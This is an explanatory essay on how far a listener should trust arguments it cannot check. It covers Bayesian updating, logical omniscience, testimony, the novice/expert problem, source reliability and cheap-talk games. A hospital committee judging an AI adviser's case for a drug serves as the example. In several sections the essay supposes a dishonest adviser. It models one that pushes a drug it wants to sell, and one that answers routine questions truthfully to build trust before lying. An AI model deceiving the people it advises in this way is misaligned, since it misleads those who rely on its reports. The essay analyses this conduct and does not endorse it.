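# Persuasion by arguments one cannot check, and trust in an AI's stated reasons

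## Persuasion, proof and the limits of checking

Persuasion by argument is the attempt to change what someone believes by giving reasons. Philosophers often contrast it with flattery, manipulation and other influences that bypass judgment, because an argument's reasons are open to inspection. In practice, inspection often fails to settle whether the argument is sound. A juror listening to a statistician, or a reader working through a two-hundred-page proof, can find no mistake and still be unable to say that there is none. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, therefore face the question of whether, and how far, a listener should change their belief when an argument seems good but they cannot verify it.

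The listener here is whoever hears an argument and must decide how much to believe its conclusion. The arguer is the person or system that presents the argument, and may have its own aims.

### Arguments and testimony

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), an argument is a structure in which premises support a conclusion. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. A valid argument whose premises are true is also sound. For example, someone might argue that no drug on a shelf works against a virus, because every drug on the shelf is an antibiotic and no antibiotic works against a virus. Anyone can confirm by reasoning alone that this argument is valid, but finding out whether it is sound requires checking what is on the shelf.

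The example shows two parts of an argument, factual claims and inferential steps. A factual claim is a premise about the world, which the listener either verifies or takes on trust. An inferential step moves from some statements to another, and a listener can judge it without knowing whether those statements are true. Many everyday arguments also consist of claims and steps, though they are neither valid nor meant to be, because their premises only make the conclusion more probable.

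A listener who accepts a factual claim because the arguer asserted it is relying on testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports wide agreement that testimony is an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way people could know as much as they usually think they do. But speakers sometimes say false things and sometimes lie, so philosophers ask when a person's word alone is enough (*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Reductionists trace the authority of testimony to perception, memory and inference, for example to the hearer's experience of how reliable such speakers are, while anti-reductionists hold that testimony has an authority of its own.

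Dutilh Novaes, in *Can arguments change minds?*, thinks argument is closer to testimony than it looks, even though an argument is supposed to let listeners see for themselves. On her account, people engage with an argument's content only after it has reached their attention and they have chosen its source over competing ones. That choice depends in large part on how reliable and trustworthy the source seems, so the source may matter more than the quality of the reasoning. She allows an exception for problems with a unique answer within a given framework, such as those in mathematics and logic, where research on group problem-solving finds that discussion among peers clearly helps. Listeners who see the right answer to such a problem can also often check it. Her claim is mainly about how people do respond to arguments, and it leaves open how they should respond when checking is impossible.

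### Facts out of reach, reasoning out of reach

Sometimes a listener cannot check an argument because they cannot verify the facts it relies on. The events may be in the past, the records may be confidential, or the experiment may be too expensive for the listener to repeat. A newspaper reader cannot rerun a clinical trial, even if the reasoning from its results is short and clear.

A listener can have all the relevant facts and still be unable to check the steps of an argument. Logicians test some formulas with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the letters in the formula and works out the result for each. Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, has two letters, so its table has four rows, and a first-year student can finish it in minutes. Each additional letter doubles the number of rows, so a formula with thirty letters needs more than a billion, although no single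 row is difficult. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check one person's beliefs for consistency. Other arguments are short but require training the listener lacks, which can make them about as hard for that listener to check.

These two obstacles correspond to two limits at the centre of the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon's theory of decision. In *Rationality, bounded*, Simon (2008) defines "bounded rationality" as rational choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limited knowledge and computational capacity. He had argued since the 1950s that people use simplified models and settle for an acceptable option instead of surveying every option and picking the best. He called this "satisficing". The short history *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a shopper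 who buys the same satisfactory jam every month without trying the others. Someone who stops looking for errors once an argument seems good enough is satisficing too.

### Credence and Bayes's rule

Changes in belief can be measured using credences, which are degrees of belief from 0, for certainty that something is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. Suppose a hospital committee is comparing two drugs and has a credence of 0.3 that drug B is better than drug A. An AI adviser then presents a long argument that B is better. The argument relies on facts the committee cannot confirm and on more reasoning than its members can follow in the time they have.

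The committee's 0.3 is its prior, the credence it holds before the new evidence comes in. Bayesian epistemology, the standard mathematical theory of credence, has a rule for what happens next. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets it out, a person who learns some evidence E drops to zero every possibility that E excludes, and then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. For a hypothesis H this gives Bayes's theorem:

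Cr(H given E) = Cr(E given H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

Writing the same equation for "not H" and dividing one by the other makes Cr(E) cancel. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

odds on H after E = odds on H before E × [Cr(E given H) / Cr(E given not H)]

The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

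Suppose the committee runs a small pilot study before it hears any argument. A favourable result has probability 0.8 if B is better and 0.2 if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The committee's credence of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. A favourable result raises the odds to 12 to 7, or a credence of 12/19, about 0.63. An unfavourable result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and lowers the credence to about 0.10.

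The committee can treat the adviser's argument in the same way, taking as its observation that the adviser has produced an argument it finds convincing. If the probability of this is 0.9 when B is better and 0.6 when it is not, the ratio is 1.5 and the committee's credence rises from 0.3 to 0.39. If the adviser could produce an equally convincing argument with probability 0.9 in either case, the ratio is 1 and the committee should stay at 0.3, however convincing it finds the argument. It is hard to find defensible values for the two probabilities, because they depend on whether the adviser might lie or leave things out, and on how often the committee overlooks an error.

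### Perfect and bounded reasoners

Standard Bayesian theory avoids a large part of this problem by assuming that a person is logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they believe. This assumption follows from how the theory divides a person's credence among a set of possibilities, with a total of 1. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so it must receive credence 1. If one statement entails another, the second holds in every possibility where the first does, so it must receive at least as much credence.

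Suppose the committee were such an agent and the adviser's argument were valid. Since the committee gives the conclusion a probability of 0.3, it must already have given the premises, taken together, no more than 0.3. It would learn nothing from the argument's steps, because it would already have worked through them all. It could still learn that a premise is true, if it trusted the adviser's word, and it could learn something from the adviser's choice of argument. A perfect reasoner could learn only such facts about the world from an argument. Philosophers discuss a related puzzle, the "scandal of deduction", about how a valid argument can inform anyone if its conclusion contains nothing beyond its premises.

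Yet people clearly do learn from deduction. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory of gravity entailed a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, while Newton's did not, and he became more confident in his theory. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for at least fifty years. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesianism points out, Einstein made no observation during the derivation, so on the usual reading of the Bayesian rule his credence should not have changed. Almost everyone agrees that he was right to raise it.

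In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) gives the example of a student who meets Peirce's Law for the first time. The student can rationally be unsure of the formula at first and grow surer as each of the four rows of its truth table comes out true. To allow for this, Pettigrew develops an idea from Ian Hacking (1967), that a world is "personally possible" for someone who has not yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or other mental activity. The usual defence of the Bayesian rules is the Dutch Book argument, which shows that a person who breaks the rules will accept a set of bets that together lose money in every possible world. This argument requires logical omniscience if only logically possible worlds count, but a limited mind can meet its requirements if the worlds that count are the personally possible ones. Following a proof then plays the same role as looking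 through a microscope, since both can rule out worlds.

Let P be the conjunction of the argument's premises and C the conclusion that B is better. Suppose that, unlike in the original story, the committee follows every step and sees that P entails C. It can then rule out the case in which P is true and C is false, and rescale its probabilities for the remaining cases so that they sum to 1.

| Combination | Credence before | Credence after |
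|---|---|---|
| P true, C true | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| P true, C false | 0.25 | 0 |
| P false, C true | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| P false, C false | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The committee's credence in the conclusion rises from 0.30 to 0.40, though nobody has learned a new fact about either drug. Its credence in the premises falls from 0.50 to 0.33, because it had thought the conclusion unlikely and has now discovered that the premises imply it. The size of each change depends on how the committee had divided its credence at the start.

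Ruling out the combination "theory true, data false" cannot explain Einstein's case, because he was already certain of the Mercury data and so gave that combination no credence. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed that the thinker also has a credence in the separate statement that the theory entails the data. Learning that this statement is true can then raise credence in the theory. Pettigrew keeps Garber's proposal for such cases and adds the direct elimination of worlds for others, such as learning what a logical symbol means.

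Philosophers still disagree about whether logical omniscience is the right ideal. Pettigrew retains it for agents with no limits of computation or storage. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, rejects it on every reading of "ideally rational". He also doubts Hacking's substitute, a rule based on personal possibility, because any proposition might look possibly false to somebody, so the rule seems to require nothing. Pettigrew answers that the rule requires different things of different people. Someone who has proved a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it fails and ought to be certain of it, even if a beginner need not be. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, uses computable analysis to prove that there are no computable finitely additive probability measures, which suggests that human weakness is not the only reason for the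 gap between the theory and real agents. This dispute makes little difference to the committee, since all sides accept that actual people fall short of omniscience.

A bounded reasoner can therefore learn from an argument's steps as well as its facts, if it can follow them. The committee in the original story cannot follow them, so it cannot rule out the possibility that the premises are true and the conclusion false. Its members know only that the argument looks right to them, and they have to consider how much more often sound arguments look right to them than unsound ones do.

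### Two simple answers

The committee could avoid that question by believing whatever it cannot refute, but this rule would be unreliable. People are poor at spotting fallacies on subjects they know little about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its entry on argument, so the committee would often find no flaw even in a bad argument. Under this rule it would adopt drug B merely because it could not think of an objection, and it would have to change its mind again when another adviser made an equally polished case for drug A.

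The opposite rule is to ignore what you cannot check. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander defends a version of this rule for fields where he knows he cannot tell good arguments from bad. He reasons that if a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, its convincingness is no evidence. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the committee stays at 0.3. The inference is correct, but it assumes that true and false arguments are equally likely to sound convincing. A listener who assumed this about every argument they could not check would learn nothing from proofs or expert analyses beyond their abilities.

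## Judging the reasoning separately from the facts

A listener who cannot check a whole argument can check parts of it and decide separately how far to trust the rest, rather than believing or ignoring all of it. The natural division is between the argument's inferential steps and its factual claims. To judge a step, the listener assumes that its premises are true and asks whether its conclusion could still be false, or how probable it would be. This takes skill and time but, unlike accepting a fact on someone's word, requires no trust in the arguer.

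People find it hard to judge an argument's reasoning separately from its facts. Levy (2026) reports in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* that most people accept as valid the argument that dogs are animals because all animals need water and dogs need water. All three statements are true, but the conclusion does not follow, since the same reasoning would show that oak trees are animals. People find such errors much more easily when they disbelieve the conclusion. They also reason better in groups whose members want to defend different conclusions. Only about 10 per cent of individuals solve the Wason selection task, a standard logic puzzle, but the success rate in groups is about 70 per cent. A hospital committee that is divided over drug B may therefore judge the steps in an adviser's argument better than a unanimous committee would.

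### When the arguer stops mattering

If a listener can follow the steps of an argument and confirm its facts, it may no longer matter who is making it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* defends this idea with a story about a listener, Arthur, and four speakers. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Both make surprising claims about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90 per cent probable and Charles's 10 per cent. David and Ernie make surprising claims about physics. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's argument contains several leaps of faith, and both say they couldn't give anyone a better explanation. Arthur thinks David's claim is 90 per cent probable and Ernie's 10 per cent.

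Arthur then asks Barry and Charles for their technical arguments, and David and Ernie for their credentials. Barry and Charles make equally good cases, and their references check out. David and Ernie have similar credentials. Barry now has at best a minor advantage over Charles, but David is still far more believable than Ernie. A good argument can make credentials almost irrelevant, but a listener who knows that a speaker has good credentials still wants to hear the argument.

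This may seem odd, since credentials and arguments moved Arthur equally far when he had only one of them. Yudkowsky explains it with a garden sprinkler that is on for 10 per cent of the night. While it is on, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of this at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night should not change this figure, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In probability theory, the sprinkler "screens off" the night from the pavement.

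On Yudkowsky's account, argument and authority form a similar chain, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

Truth → Argument goodness → Expert belief

A true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, which is in turn a sign that the claim is true. A listener who already knows how good the argument is has no use for the expert's belief as a sign of it:

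P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Knowing the middle item removes a connection in the chain from truth to expert belief, but it creates one when the arrows from both other items point into the middle. For example, if you roll two dice, seeing the first doesn't help you predict the second. Once you know that they sum to 7, a 6 on the first means a 1 on the second.

Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.3 in some claim. A good argument for it exists with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. An expert accepts the claim with probability 0.9 if there is a good argument and 0.1 if there is none. Learning that a good argument exists multiplies the listener's odds by 4. Learning that the expert also accepts the claim leaves the odds unchanged, because, given a good argument, the expert accepts the claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true.

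Now suppose the listener cannot tell for certain whether the argument is good. A good argument convinces this listener with probability 0.9, and a bad one with probability 0.6.

| What the listener learns | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.30 |
| An expert accepts the claim | 0.55 |
| The argument is good | 0.63 |
| The argument is good, and an expert accepts the claim | 0.63 |
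| The argument seems good | 0.35 |
| The argument seems good, and an expert accepts the claim | 0.57 |

When a listener can say only that an argument seems good, the expert's opinion is worth more than the argument. Yudkowsky makes the same exception for a listener who can't follow a technical argument. To that listener, the speaker is merely uttering "mystical syllables", and whether to believe them depends a great deal on the speaker's authority.

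The equation also fails if an expert's belief reflects anything besides the argument the listener has heard. Ernie's credentials become irrelevant only if he has given every reason he relied on, including any authorities he listened to himself. Good authorities are also more likely to know about counterevidence, and a listener who has heard a speaker's evidence still lacks whatever the speaker overlooked or deliberately left out. Judging the strength of a step may also take intuition that comes only with thirty years of experience. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. He thinks a stronger argument easily outweighs this small advantage. When he once found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, for example, the algebra was enough to establish it.

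### Proofs that work without trust

Mathematics comes closest to making the arguer irrelevant. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof "transferable" if a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering each of its steps. A reader can learn from a transferable proof even if she distrusts its author, as long as she already accepts the premises and can see for herself that each step follows.

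Easwaran uses this idea to explain why mathematicians refuse to count some arguments as proofs even though they are very unlikely to be wrong. One example is the Miller-Rabin test, which checks whether a large number p is prime. The test picks several smaller numbers at random and checks whether each has a certain relation to p, which a computer can do quickly. If p is prime, no smaller number has this relation to it. If p is not prime, at least three quarters of them do. Finding even one number with the relation therefore proves that p is not prime. If all ten of ten random choices lack it, p is very probably prime, because a number that is not prime would produce this result with a probability of at most 1/4¹⁰, or less than one in a million.

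Suppose an author publishes the ten choices as evidence that p is prime. A reader can repeat all ten calculations but cannot tell from the list whether the author chose the numbers at random. If p is not prime, up to a quarter of the smaller numbers may still pass, and a dishonest author could search for ten of them. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much the reader trusts the author. The reader needs no such trust to accept that p is not prime, because a single number for which the relation holds proves it, however the author found that number.

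Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that parts of Easwaran's definition do not suit the question, and that randomised arguments are transferable on any definition that does. But a reader who repeats the test with her own random numbers gets her confidence from her own test, and the author's list has contributed little beyond the suggestion that p is worth testing.

Ordinary proofs can also be too long for anyone to check alone. Dozens of mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, in publications totalling around 10,000 pages, and no one person has followed all of it. Easwaran accepts that every reader of such a proof may have to take some parts on testimony, but replies that no particular step depends on testimony, because an expert could check any one of them. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects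 of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, are less sure that this reply applies to the Four Colour Theorem, whose proof in the 1970s used a computer to check a huge number of cases because there were too many for a person.

If a proof is transferable, it should not matter what wrote it, but Tanswell and Berg also argue that proofs written by language models are harder to check than human ones, and that human checking cannot give them the mathematical justification they lack. Their objection would hold even if the models became reliable. It is strongest for long proofs that no program has verified, since a reader who can follow every step of a short proof has little reason to ask what wrote it.

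### When the arguer supplies the facts

Facts supplied by the arguer are testimony, even when the argument is valid. A mathematician who distrusts an author can still start from premises she already accepts, but the hospital committee relies on the adviser for most of what it knows about drug B. In Yudkowsky's story, Arthur looked up the references. If he couldn't have, Barry's reputation would have mattered again, since anyone can build a valid argument on invented data.

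Suppose the adviser reduces its case to four factual claims: B cures more patients than A, works faster, has fewer serious side effects and costs less. The committee agrees that a drug with all four advantages is better, and that a drug with only some of them may or may not be. The committee can therefore see that the conclusion follows from the four claims. It cannot check the claims, but it trusts the adviser enough to give each a credence of 0.9.

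If the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

If they are all true, B is better. If at least one is false, the argument fails, and the committee might return to its prior of 0.3. Its credence that B is better is then

0.656 × 1 + 0.344 × 0.3 = 0.76

The committee's credence in the conclusion should end up well above 0.3 and well below the 0.9 it gives each claim. Strictly, the credence it falls back on if any claim is false should be slightly lower than 0.3, because the original 0.3 already included some chance that all four claims were true. If that chance was 0.05, the fallback is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26, and the credence in the conclusion is 0.75. Doubt about the reasoning would lower it further. With the fallback kept at 0.3 for simplicity, a committee only 90 per cent sure that the conclusion followed would have a credence of about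 0.71. A longer argument also lowers the credence, even though each claim looks as solid as before. With ten independent claims at 0.9 each, the same fallback and no doubt about the reasoning, the probability that all are true is 0.35 and the credence in the conclusion is 0.54.

Multiplying the four credences is correct only if the claims are independent, and they are not when one source supplies them all. If the committee's only doubt is whether the adviser is reliable, the four claims may be either all true or all false. The probability that all are true is then 0.9, and the credence in the conclusion is 0.93. At the opposite extreme, no two of the claims can be false together, which gives 0.6 for all four and 0.72 for the conclusion. A credence of 0.9 in each claim is compatible with any values between these extremes.

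The figure of 0.93 should not reassure the committee, because it rests entirely on the judgment that the adviser is reliable with probability 0.9. More claims from the same adviser would not make that judgment any safer. If the adviser is lying, all the claims may be false together, and 0.3 may no longer be the right credence to fall back on.

### Relying on someone else's reasons

The committee still has to justify the 0.9 itself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can rationally believe something because they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. This can hold even if the first person has not done the research, could not do it, cannot assess it and might not understand it. Hardwig accepts relativity, although he doubts he has the mathematical ability to follow the evidence. He points out that if beliefs like this were irrational,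 people would become less rational as their culture came to know more.

Hardwig denies that such reasons are evidence for the claim itself. In his view, the case against smoking does not get stronger when a layman learns that a researcher has evidence that smoking causes cancer, because that evidence already existed. A Bayesian would say that the researcher's belief is evidence for anyone who has not seen the data. This disagreement is partly about what "evidence" means, and it does not affect Hardwig's main point, which is that the layman's reasons depend on the researcher's. Expert belief in Yudkowsky's chain depends in the same way on the argument behind it.

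Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layman can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is a good one. The layman may have to accept that the objection fails even though it still seems good to him. Hardwig makes an exception for evidence that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. A listener who cannot test an expert's arguments has much more reason to ask about motives than other experts do, since they can test the arguments directly.

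Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that reported how often a certain kind of particle appears. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after about as much work had gone into the equipment. The team then divided the analysis among five regional groups, one of which spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper, and none could have done the whole experiment alone.

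In a team like this, people trust one another's inferences as well as one another's facts. Hardwig sketches a chain in which one person establishes a fact, a second draws a conclusion from it, and a third combines that conclusion with somebody else's result. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for the final claim. Hardwig says that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows the claim. Either way, an expert asked for "the argument" may give a summary whose parts the expert has not checked.

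### Choosing between experts

Hardwig thinks that a layman who asks the right questions will catch only the more obvious quacks, and may have to suspend belief when experts disagree. Goldman (2001) is somewhat more hopeful in *Experts*, where he asks how a novice could reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other.

An expert's arguments can help a novice in two ways. A novice who comes to know that the premises are true and support the conclusion has what Goldman calls direct justification. This is rarely possible, because much of an expert's argument consists of "esoteric" statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess. Indirect justification comes from how the experts perform. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves important points unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman adds four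 other cues: agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past track record.

None of these cues is much use if an impostor can produce it as easily as an expert. Suppose 80 per cent of experts answer objections quickly and smoothly, but only 20 per cent of impostors do. A quick, smooth answer then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of expertise. If coaching raises the impostors' share to 80 per cent, the ratio drops to 1 and the cue no longer helps distinguish experts from impostors. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Having a reply to every point is only slightly harder to fake, because a novice who cannot assess the replies cannot tell a real rebuttal from something that sounds like one.

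An arguer can also manufacture agreement. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Learning that a follower agrees with the guru adds nothing to learning the guru's view, however many followers there are. More generally, if expert X already believes a hypothesis H, the extra weight of Y's agreement is the ratio

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

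If Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 1, even if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time. Y's agreement counts only if Y could have noticed X's mistake, for example by running a separate experiment or looking for objections X had missed. A novice who wants to use this cue has to find out how the supporters reached their view, not just how many there are.

Credentials are harder to fake if the novice confirms them with the institution that issued them. They show that other experts once judged someone competent, but not that the person is being honest now. Evidence of bias is useful mainly when it counts against an expert. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.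 A committee learns something important if it discovers that the maker of drug B paid for the adviser. It learns less if it finds no such payment, because an arguer with a hidden interest would try to look disinterested.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. In 2001 few people could have worked out whether an eclipse would occur over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, the committee could look at the adviser's earlier recommendations and see which patients recovered. When questions have many possible answers, a run of correct ones is hard to explain as luck. An expert with a proven record can also vouch for others whose records the novice cannot check.

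Even so, an arguer can make a poor record look good by showing only its successes. The committee would need a record of every recommendation the adviser made, written before the results were known. Often no such record exists, and Goldman notes that a juror has no chance to investigate the past performance of rival witnesses. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can solve the problem. Levy points out that unreliable sources can seem trustworthy even to intelligent and rational people.

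A full record would still give the committee far better evidence than polished answers or a long list of supporters, because the adviser cannot make patients recover by arguing well. But a record of correct answers on routine cases shows mainly that the adviser is competent. An adviser with something to gain from drug B might have answered every earlier question honestly and still lie about this one.

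## Believing a source that may be lying

The hospital committee can include its doubts about the adviser in the same calculation as its doubts about drug B. Suppose it thinks the adviser is honest and correct with probability 0.8, in which case the adviser says B is better exactly when it is. Otherwise the adviser wants to sell B and always says it is better. Honesty here concerns only the drugs, since whether an AI adviser correctly reports how it reached its answer is a separate question. The committee's credence that B is better is still 0.3, and the adviser now says that it is.

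### What one message changes

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, describe a simple model for such cases, similar to one that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used in 2003. It has three variables: whether the claim is true, whether the source is reliable, and what the source reports. The report depends on the other two, which start out independent of each other. To find how probable the report is if the claim is true, the listener averages over reliable and unreliable sources:

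P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same formula with "false" in place of "true" gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If B is better, the adviser says so whether or not it is honest, so the probability of the report is 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. If B is not better, only a dishonest adviser says it is, so the probability is 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.2, or 5. The committee's odds rise from 3:7 to 15:7, which is a credence of 0.68.

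The report also changes what the committee should think of the adviser. Imagine 100 cases like this one.

| | Cases in 100 | What the adviser says |
|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser, B better | 24 | B is better |
| Honest adviser, B not better | 56 | B is not better |
| Dishonest adviser, B better | 6 | B is better |
| Dishonest adviser, B not better | 14 | B is better |

The adviser says that B is better in 44 cases. B is better in 30 of them, which again gives 0.68, but the adviser is honest in only 24. The committee's credence that the adviser is honest therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.55, even though the committee now thinks the adviser's claim is probably true. It falls because a dishonest adviser was certain to recommend B, while an honest one had only a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If the adviser had said that B was not better, the committee could have been sure that this was true and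 that the adviser was honest.

With any other level of trust, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability that the adviser is dishonest.

| Trust in the adviser before | Likelihood ratio | Credence that B is better | Trust in the adviser after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

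An adviser loses more trust when its claim is less plausible. If the committee had started with a credence of only 0.05 that B was better, the same message from an adviser it trusted at 0.8 would have raised that credence to 0.21 and lowered its trust to 0.17.

The effect of a recommendation also depends on how the source might be unreliable. Suppose the committee worries that the adviser is incompetent, and that an incompetent adviser picks a drug by tossing a coin. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.1, or 9, because a coin toss picks the wrong drug only half the time. The committee's credence in B rises to 0.79 and its trust falls only to 0.71. If its credence in B had started at 0.6, its trust would have risen to 0.83. A plausible claim is evidence that an adviser is competent, but it never raises trust in an adviser who is suspected of being a salesman for that claim.

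A second adviser can restore some of the lost trust. If the committee trusts this adviser at 0.8 too, and the second adviser's honesty is independent of the first's, their agreement raises credence in B from 0.68 to 0.91 and trust in the first adviser from 0.55 to 0.73. Bovens and Hartmann studied how agreement between several messages affects belief in both the sources and the claims. Hahn and colleagues report that people's judgments in later experiments fitted some of these predictions remarkably well.

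The adviser might try to overcome the committee's doubts by claiming stronger evidence, but Hahn and colleagues show that this can work only up to a point. In one of their calculations, the listener trusts the source at 0.6, and credence levels off below certainty even when the reported evidence, taken at face value, has a likelihood ratio of about ten trillion. A stronger claim can even raise credence less than a modest one. Suppose a dishonest adviser always says that the trials leave no doubt about B, while an honest one says so only when it is true, which is half the time if B is better and never if it isn't. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2)/0.2, or 3, and raises the committee's credence only to 0.56.

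Hahn and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether people combine source and content as the model requires. In the first, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues in which, for example, someone said that a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Both the source and the number of experiments affected the ratings, and the number had a larger effect when the source was *Science*.

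The second experiment measured the beliefs of 120 undergraduates before and after they read a message about a fictional energy drink. When the message consisted of endorsements from sports stars, it changed beliefs significantly more if it came from a consumer watchdog than from the circular email. When it cited statistics and "independent scientific tests", the source made no significant difference. The psychologists note that this is compatible with Bayesian reasoning, since a strong argument from a good source leaves less room for further change. But anyone can put invented test results into an email. The experiment cannot show whether the students believed the email's statistics more than they should have, because it had only 20 people in each group and did not measure how much they trusted either source.

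### When the source chooses its words

So far the dishonest adviser has said the same thing however the committee interprets it. A cleverer adviser would notice that the committee discounts boasts and would make the modest claim instead. The committee might expect this and discount modest claims too. Economists study such situations as games and look for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. They call talk "cheap" when making a claim does not in itself leave the speaker worse off and nobody can verify the claim.

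The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose, for example, that the committee decides to use both drugs and asks the adviser what share of patients should get B. The adviser knows the best share, but the committee considers every figure from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The committee wants to choose the best share, while the adviser wants one 10 percentage points higher. Each side is worse off the further the chosen share is from the one it wants, in either direction.

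If the committee took the adviser's figures literally, the adviser would add 10 to each of them. If the committee then subtracted 10, the adviser would add 20. The committee therefore can't trust exact figures, but it can trust a report that uses one of two vague words. Suppose "low" means a best share below 30 and "high" means one above 30. The committee chooses the middle of the range it hears, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". An adviser who knows that the best share is exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 points from either choice. If the best share is lower, the adviser prefers 15, and if it is higher, the adviser prefers 65, so it has no reason to use the wrong word. "High" has to cover a much wider range than "low" so that an adviser who exaggerated would overshoot its own target.

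When the two sides' targets are 10 points apart, no equilibrium has more than two such words. A gap of 5 points allows three, a gap of 2 allows five, and a gap of 25 or more lets no useful information through. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that in every equilibrium the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth is in. If the two sides settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges, the receiver does better the more similar their preferences are. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirms the theorem.

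Cheap talk can also fail completely. If the committee ignores everything the adviser says, the adviser has no reason to match its words to the facts, and the committee is then right to ignore them. This "babbling" equilibrium, as economists call it, is possible even between people who want the same thing, although both would be better off understanding each other. When the adviser wants B chosen whatever the facts and the committee knows this, no better equilibrium exists. The committee stays at 0.3, as in the top row of the table of trust levels. Cheap talk moved it to 0.68 only because the adviser might have been honest.

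### Trust earned on small questions

The committee might hope to judge the adviser's honesty from its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. That gives the adviser a reason to build a reputation by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. As Morris (1997) describes the result, an adviser with bad motives sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

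Suppose the adviser answered ten routine questions that the committee could later check, and all ten answers were right. How much this should raise the committee's trust depends on how a dishonest adviser would have answered. The table starts from a trust of 0.8 and assumes that an honest adviser always gets routine questions right.

| How often a dishonest adviser answers routine questions truthfully | Trust after ten correct answers | Credence in B once the adviser recommends it |
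|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Always | 0.80 | 0.68 |

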